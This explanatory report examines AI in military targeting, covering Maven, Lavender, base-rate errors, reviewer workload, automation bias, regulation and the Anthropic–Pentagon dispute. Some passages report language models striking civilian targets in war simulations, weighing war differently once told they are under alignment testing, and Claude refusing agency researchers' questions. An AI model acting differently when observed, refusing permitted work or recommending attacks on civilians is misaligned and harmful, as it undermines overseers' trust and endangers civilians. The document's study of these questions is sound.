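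This reasoning could support a duty to use AI that warns when civilians are present. If a unit has a reliable alert and checking it takes a few seconds, ignoring it before a planned strike would be hard to excuse. A duty to use autonomous weapons would need much more evidence, because the state would have to show that the weapon harms fewer civilians than a person with the same sensors and warnings. No study described here makes that comparison.

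### Warning of civilians and nominating targets

AI that warns that civilians are present and AI that nominates targets may use the same recognition software, but their mistakes have different consequences. A false warning delays a strike or lets a target escape. A missed warning usually leaves civilians in the danger they were already in, whereas a false nomination can start an attack on people nobody would otherwise have targeted.

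Suppose a program detects 70 per cent of what it is built to find and raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of the cases where there is nothing to find. Used as a warning in 100 planned strikes, ten of which would hit unseen civilians, it catches seven of the ten and needlessly interrupts 18 others. Another program with the same error rates searches 1,000 houses for the ten that fighters are using. It finds seven of them but also proposes 198 civilian houses as targets. These numbers are invented, but they show why a program good enough to stop some bad strikes may be far too unreliable to propose strikes.

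A warning system can still do harm if officers treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are there. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a check built by Palantir, a company with a major role in the Maven system, that searches around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always consults the no-strike list, but users choose the other data, the search radius and the number of checks. With a small radius and old data, it could give no warning about a crowded street. Palantir also offers AI that looks for civilians in sources such as photographs and social media posts, and a targeting officer can accept or reject what it finds.

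The same software could shorten approvals. Spink sees a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to understand who lives around a target. David Deptula, the retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war, embraces such tools but says he would not use them against a Chinese invasion fleet, in a war with thousands of targets a day. A defence official speaking anonymously to the magazine warned that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. The official thought anything that reduced the harm even slightly in such a war was worth considering.

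## How learned targeting systems nominate targets, and how they err

Software that warns that civilians are present can use the same recognition models as software that proposes targets. The best-known systems that propose targets are the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender. The armed forces that use them have published little about the systems' errors, so most of what outsiders know comes from official demonstrations, a few test results and interviews with officers.

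### Maven, from drone video to strike order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter. In an early demonstration that cost $120,000, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. Google supplied some of the first algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, the platform that American forces now use.

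People labelled at least four million images of military objects, such as warships, to train the recognition models, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. A trained model draws a box around anything in a new image that resembles one of the labelled classes. On the Maven screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A clinic missing from the no-strike list would presumably get no blue box.

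Maven also takes in data other than images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The platform combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, a process called data fusion. An analyst can see, for example, that a suspicious call came from the same place as a boxed vehicle.

Analysts are supposed to check the labels. When a user selects a detected target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour,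 but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not the share of proposed targets that were correct.

### What language models do in Maven

Maven has also used Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. A former Maven official told Manson that they can process thousands of detections from the image models and search them for patterns over time.

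Accounts differ on how close Claude has come to choosing targets. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. In a CNN report, several sources familiar with the 2026 war in Iran describe Claude and similar tools flagging potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Manson says in an interview that language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding targets through computer vision (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

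These accounts are compatible if image models find the objects and the language model then sorts them using written intelligence. They are also compatible with Defense Secretary Hegseth's assurance to senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", since a person still approves the list.

According to Manson in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. The model it uses may since have changed, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on military use of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

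### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb, and its Lavender system marks people. A 2023 press report cited by The Conversation described the Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, produced with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The investigation is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and were directly involved in AI targeting, according to the version on Progressive Hub.

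In a 2021 book, an Israeli officer described software that learns to nominate targets. He used a pen name, but Abraham, in *‘Lavender’*, identifies him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. The software is given records of known militants and learns which features they share, such as membership of the same chat groups or frequent changes of phone. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those militants. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, describes such systems as ranking people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Someone has to choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, and lowering it produces more names.

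According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers broad approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thorough checks, and some reviews reportedly took about 20 seconds. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a suspect came home, often to his family.

The army disputes much of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army's position is that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions. In its response to the reporting, the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

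Both sides agree that Israeli intelligence officers used AI in the Gaza campaign, and Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is mainly over how officers used its output, and the records that could settle it are secret. The accounts of six officers are good evidence that some units treated Lavender's list almost as an order, but weaker evidence about the whole army.

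### Israeli thresholds and phone data

The same sources said that the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024). The Washington Post investigation gave a limit of 15 for a high-level member, so the reports differ on which rank the number applied to. Such a limit is useful only if the army can estimate how many people are in the house, and Fortune reports that some of the systems often got this number wrong.

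An invented example shows how Israel's reported estimates from mobile-phone data could fail. Ten houses on a street have ten residents each. Half of the street's phones have gone, so the software estimates that five people remain in each house. But families tend to leave together, so five houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. The estimate of 50 people for the street is correct, but the estimate for each house is off by five.

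If the army waits until a marked man is at home, it will bomb only occupied houses. In this example, the estimate would then always be half the true number. The error grows if the remaining families have taken in relatives, or if people are still there but cannot charge their phones.

### Why a good classifier can flag mostly civilians

Fighters are usually a small minority of the population, so any system that screens everyone is much less reliable than it sounds. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A classifier (a program that sorts people into groups) finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

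- It correctly flags 90 per cent of 20,000 fighters, or 18,000 people.
- It wrongly flags 5 per cent of 980,000 others, or 49,000 people.
- It flags 67,000 people in total, of whom 18,000, or 27 per cent, are fighters.

Nearly three-quarters of the people on the list are therefore not fighters, although the classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of the civilians it scores. Civilians outnumber fighters so heavily that a 5 per cent error rate wrongly puts more civilians on the list than there are fighters in the population.

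The share of flagged people who are fighters depends heavily on whom the army screens. If it ran the same classifier on 10,000 people who were already under suspicion, half of them fighters, it would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag 250. About 95 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. A developer who tests a system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians may therefore report a much higher share than the army would get by screening a whole city.

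An official who calls a system "90 per cent accurate" could be referring to any of several measures:

| What "90 per cent accurate" could mean | Usual name | Result in the example of 1,000,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds 90 per cent of the fighters | Recall | 90 per cent |
| 90 per cent of all its answers are right | Overall accuracy | 95 per cent |
| 90 per cent of the people it flags are fighters | Precision | 27 per cent |
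| The system gives its own answer a 90 per cent chance of being right | Confidence | Unknown until someone checks the answers |

Overall accuracy is the least informative of these measures when fighters are rare, because a program that flagged nobody would still correctly classify 98 per cent of the adults in the example. Precision matters most to the people on the list, but high precision is hard to achieve. To reach 90 per cent precision while still finding 18,000 fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the 980,000 civilians, or about 0.2 per cent.

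Nover and others report an error rate of 10 per cent for Lavender. If this means that a tenth of the 37,000 people it marked were not militants, it marked about 3,700 by mistake. The figure can hardly mean that Lavender wrongly marked a tenth of the civilians it screened, because Gaza had roughly a million adults, and if the army screened most of them, Lavender would have produced far more than 37,000 names. Even under the first interpretation, the error rate depends on who checked the sample and whom they counted as a militant.

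### Measured accuracy

Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, received the software at the end of 2017, found it useless, and disconnected it. They later found it somewhat useful, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

The most widely quoted test results are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

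The summary does not state whether 60 per cent is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right, and a targeting officer would need both figures. It also compares the software with analysts, but in normal use analysts check the software, and the two together may do better than either alone. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models, so the figures may be out of date.

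Newer official statements give outsiders little to compare with the 60 per cent figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced Maven's image-recognition models. MeriTalk reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two AI models, one of them within Maven. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director said that one unit had cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise. Accreditation shows that a model passed a test, but outsiders cannot judge the test without its error rates, and the gain in speed does not show whether the targets were correct.

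Recognition on board drones seems to be harder still. Manson says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the American drones she investigated. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and the software could sometimes pick out a Chinese destroyer. Some planners would accept such performance at sea in wartime, after civilian ships have had time to leave. If nearly every vessel left in an area is hostile, the high base rate means that even a mediocre detector will mostly flag hostile ones.

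### Stale records

A learned system can analyse a current image correctly but combine it with outdated information. The image may show that a building is standing, while the database entry that labels it a headquarters is ten years old. An outdated entry like this has been linked to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Data fusion can make the problem harder to notice, because one map symbol may combine live video with a record that nobody has reviewed for years.

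Records about people go out of date faster. If a militant gives his old phone to a cousin, a system that scores people by their phone records may flag the cousin for the militant's calls. Even an accurate alert that a man has come home is out of date once he goes out again. Israeli officers reportedly bombed some houses after the target had left, when only his family was inside.

A partial remedy is to show the age of every piece of evidence and block a nomination if the key record is too old. This would not have helped the cousin, because the phone record was recent and only the phone's owner had changed.

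### Conditions unlike the training data

A recognition model learns from the images its developers give it and is unreliable on scenes that look very different. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, as Bateman and Manson discuss. American staff gathered new satellite images, asked contractors for better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight, using images of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. The models improved, and the Americans were soon passing locations to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day.

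This shows that developers can fix the problem quickly, at least when the enemy's armour is parked for miles along a road, and that a model's past accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy in the first weeks of a new war. An opponent can also use camouflage and decoys to make conditions unfamiliar to the model.

The failure is more dangerous if the software gives no sign that its output is unreliable. In 2021, the US Air Force tried an experimental targeting program that was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. It had been trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle, and then had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in Military Times, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who checked only the low-confidence detections would have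 missed many of the errors.

### Labels that treat the dead as fighters

A system trained on past strikes also learns any mistakes in the records of those strikes, as it would have from the video of the Razzo houses. Such mistakes are hard to avoid if a military labels the men it kills as fighters unless someone proves otherwise.

Testing the system against the same labels can also hide the problem. Suppose 100 men died in past strikes and 20 were farmers who carried tools at night, but the files list all 100 as fighters. A system trained on similar files will learn to flag men who carry tools at night. If it then flags all 100 men in a test, its measured precision will be 100 per cent, although the true figure is 80. More data of the same kind will not correct this, and each new strike on a farmer will add another wrong example.

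Labels can also be wrong because the category is too broad. Lavender's developers reportedly included civil defence workers among the Hamas operatives in its training data. These workers may have been on the Hamas government's payroll, but that does not make them fighters. Software trained on such labels would also flag other people who lived and communicated as they did.

It would help to train and test only on cases that independent investigators had confirmed, including cases where they found that the dead were civilians. Developers cannot measure a system's false alarms without a trustworthy record of past ones, so weaknesses in civilian harm assessment become a technical problem for them.

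### Detection and identification at Barisha

Detection means finding an object, such as a vehicle, while identification means establishing that it is a lawful target. Getting from detection to identification requires judging what type of vehicle it is, who is in it and what they are doing. An image model may classify the type of vehicle well but have no information about who is in it or what they are doing.

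In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm worker, home after a day at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

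Helicopters fired on the van, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the inference that it was hostile was wrong. The public accounts do not explain how much weight the commander gave to the detection, so they do not establish that Maven caused the strike. But without the detection, the van might have driven past unnoticed. A better detector can therefore increase civilian harm if it brings more vehicles to people's attention without making it clearer who is inside.

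One member of the Maven team has argued that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Software that spotted the children in time might have prevented the deaths. But even a model that recognised every object perfectly would have identified a white Corolla and a man loading containers, as the analysts did.

Bystanders can also be harmed when the target is correctly identified. Airwars describes what could be the first admission by any military that an AI-assisted strike harmed a civilian. The man who died, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, was standing a few metres from a parked car when an American strike hit the car, according to his family.

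### Language models in simulated wars

Now that language models help to rank targets, researchers have begun to test how they treat civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of these actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

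LLaMA ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Across all three models, the average casualty value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

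The rise over time is the most useful finding, because a single-question test would not reveal it. The absolute numbers are less informative, partly because half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. With six countries taking three actions over 14 turns, a simulation could contain up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were under 1.5 per cent of that total. No human players took the same test, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models were also general-purpose versions, and companies have since released newer ones.

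In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They measured how often each model's recommendation complied with the laws of war when a legal limit applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 92 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop in the field scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing these models to save memory reduced compliance further, to 7.5 per cent in the worst case.

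Models that complied with the law less often were also worse at mentioning the relevant legal limit, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from failing to identify it. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Refusal rates were a poor guide to legal judgement, as GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer more than twice as often as Claude but complied with the law less often.

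The scores warrant some caution. Military law experts wrote the checklists, but three of the nine language models under test applied them, including the two that ranked first and second. The scenarios also described the situation in writing, so a model could score well by respecting a hospital that the text mentioned, without having to recognize that a building in an intelligence file is a hospital.

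*ARMOR 2025* (2026) describes a simpler test, with 519 prompts based on American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. The 21 models tested varied substantially in how well they followed the rules. Such a test can rule out a model that does not know the law, but applying the law to incomplete intelligence takes more than knowing it.

All these results may also depend on whether the models recognise that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers told models that they were taking an alignment test, which checks whether a model's behaviour matches human values. The models then gave less weight to a war's chance of success and to public support for it. For nine of them, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The cue was blunter than anything in normal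 use, but if subtler cues have a similar effect, a model could give more weight to civilian harm in a benchmark than when an officer asks it to rank targets.

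## What human approval of a machine-nominated target can check

Armed forces that use software to nominate targets stress that people make the final decision. Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it can notice a wrong target and stop the strike.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people overseeing an automated system. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Official statements about targeting usually describe a person in the loop. How much that person can check depends on whether they have independent evidence, enough time, knowledge of how the system fails, and authority to refuse without penalty.

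### What a reviewer needs

In a hypothetical case, software nominates a house because a militant's phone has spent three nights there. To test the nomination, a reviewer needs evidence that could prove it wrong, such as drone video of children leaving for school. The phone record cannot provide that test because the software has already used it. Without independent evidence, the reviewer can still check that the coordinates match the photograph, that the house is not on the no-strike list and that someone has made a collateral damage estimate. These checks catch clerical errors, but a nomination can pass all of them even if it identifies the wrong family's house.

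A reviewer who has the evidence but only a minute to look at it will choose the fastest checks. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, more time to read the file won't help. The strike has to wait while someone sends a drone or questions a source.

The reviewer also needs to know how often the software is wrong about this kind of target, and under what conditions. In the earlier invented example of a territory with a million adults, 27 per cent of the people the classifier flagged were fighters. If she knows this, she will treat a nomination as a lead to investigate, but if she has heard only that the system is "95 per cent accurate", she may treat it as near proof. She must also know where the information came from. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely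 on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

Finally, suppose she concludes the house is a family home. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a 20-minute written explanation, or if her commander counts approvals per shift, she has a reason to approve doubtful targets. If she has no power to refuse, she can record her objection, but the strike goes ahead.

A low refusal rate could mean that the nominations are good or that nobody is checking them. An armed force could test the reviewers by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue during an exercise and counting how many they reject.

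### The arithmetic of pace

General Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 American bombing campaign against Iran, said in 2026 that his command had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If 1,000 targets arrived in a day and 20 reviewers were always on duty, they would have 28,800 minutes between them (20 × 24 × 60), or about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would take at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

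The table shows how the time changes with the number of targets. The last row uses the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process with language models, although processing a target does not mean striking it.

| Targets in 24 hours | One review per target | Two reviews per target | Reviewers needed on duty to spend an hour on each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes each | 9 |
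| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes each | 42 |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes each | 209 |

Splitting review time between two people can let more errors through than giving it all to one. Suppose 20 of 100 nominations are wrong, and one reviewer with 29 minutes catches 80 per cent of the errors, so four get through. If two independent reviewers with 14 minutes each catch only half, five get through. In this example, two reviewers do better only if each catches more than about 55 per cent of the errors. If both read the same misleading file, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the second review adds much less.

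The review time a target needs can also differ widely from the average. A missile launcher in open desert may need five minutes. If 700 of the 1,000 targets are that simple, the other 300 can have 84 minutes each. Software that sorts targets well could give reviewers more time for the difficult ones. But someone has to decide which targets are simple, and a building that has been in the files for years as a military base can look simpler than it is. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 come in within an hour, the 20 reviewers have six minutes for each, however quiet the rest of the day is.

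Even 29 minutes is short compared with the surveillance before some past strikes. American teams followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for about eight hours and still misidentified him. Watching each of 1,000 daily targets for eight hours would require more than 330 teams working at once.

### The 20-second checks in Gaza

The Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described much faster reviews. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Such a check might catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to a woman, but not if it had passed to another man.

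The army rejected this account. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation for this and did not study Gaza themselves.

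Staffing alone can't settle the dispute. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, spending 29 minutes on each name, would need 37 days to get through the list. A large army could have managed that, so the careful reviews it describes were feasible, but some units may still have ignored a rule requiring independent examination. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and what they looked at, would be much better evidence.

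If the footnote is right, a commander made an important decision before any individual review when he set the system's confidence threshold. He was over the loop, and his choice affected thousands of people at once. To choose responsibly, he needed a reliable measurement of how many civilians would be on the list at each threshold.

### Experiments on trust and distrust

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments on targeting test only whether people follow wrong advice.

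*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, reports two experiments with simulated armed drones. The first had 135 participants and the second 423, according to the Houston Herald. Participants briefly saw eight target photos marked friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to fire at individual targets. An AI system then gave a second opinion, which was actually random, and participants could change their minds. According to UC Merced, where most of the team works, the researchers warned participants that the advice could be wrong.

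About two-thirds of the participants let the advice sway them, according to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent, no better than chance. They seem to have taken the task seriously. UC Merced reports that before starting they saw images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

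The participants were not trained drone crews, and they had only a fading memory of the photos to check the advice against. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when reviewers have no independent evidence to return to. The researchers never told participants whether their final choices were right. Real reviewers may not find out either, since assessments after strikes miss many civilian deaths.

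Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task in which people could check the answer. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia, with only urban residents in the last two. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

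People with the least background in AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers trust the system more without teaching them when to doubt it.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians.

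This is encouraging for military training, but the two groups differed in more than training. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that gap. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and none of them was under pressure from a commander to answer. Samotin works at West Point, and Horowitz led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update of its autonomy directive, so independent replication would be useful.

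The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the cadets could not use the description to judge whether the advice was right. If a label overstates a real system's testing, the same habit could make officers more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

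Cadets and civilians also showed signs of distrust. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials counted, much more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials counted roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect self-confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

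Distrust of a machine's output can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Research outside the military suggests that people often want to check AI before relying on it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's help in 59 per cent of 392 trials, rejected it in 29 per cent and delegated fully in 12 per cent. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control in 79 per cent of trials. These figures do not measure whether the checks would have caught an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges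 in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. It also cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but its users may be less likely to notice the ones it makes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

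### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons does little to secure these conditions for people who approve targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

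Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* explains that some autonomous weapons need a further review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include certain operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. When the department updated the directive in 2023, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

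Decision-support systems generally don't need the senior review because the directive classifies each system used in an attack separately. Suppose Maven proposes a building, an officer approves it and a crew drops a guided bomb on it. The department does not treat Maven as a weapon system because it does not release the bomb, and since the bomb does not choose the building, it is not an autonomous weapon. Neither system therefore needs the senior review, even if the officer had ten seconds to decide and no independent evidence.

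Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the Pentagon's 2020 AI guidelines, which also call for "appropriate levels of judgment". But they do not set a minimum review time or a maximum error rate for nominations.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive and, according to CSIS, annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security called for tighter definitions. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

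### Proposals in Congress

The House committee's proposal, which was not yet law by mid-November 2026, would extend the directive to mission planning and could bring some decision-support software under it. Wider coverage would give senior officials a chance to demand error rates before commands start using a system. It would not give reviewers more time during a war unless the new rules also limited the number of targets per reviewer.

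On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. Hearings could reveal facts the public lacks, such as how often reviewers reject nominated targets.

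### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Because of that focus on autonomous weapons, the talks also mostly leave out software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

The negotiators have nevertheless considered the people who use these weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote a provisional text from May 2025 that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

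Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites diplomats who said that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

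The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This goes further than more general discussion, but it doesn't guarantee a treaty or any particular rule.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution, backed by 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, that called for negotiations. Some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. That would remove the veto, but a treaty written without the main military powers might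 not bind the states most likely to use the weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, one attempt to limit military AI has come from a supplier. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These limits would not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to rank targets for an officer to approve.

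After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026. The designations let his department bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic challenged both, and in August a federal court in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

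On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The majority also held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

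The Pentagon has a fair point that commanders need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Seventeen former national security officials, in a brief supporting a rehearing, countered that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to such a designation. A contract restricts only one supplier's product, and the department can look for another supplier with fewer conditions, but a law could apply the same limits to all suppliers.

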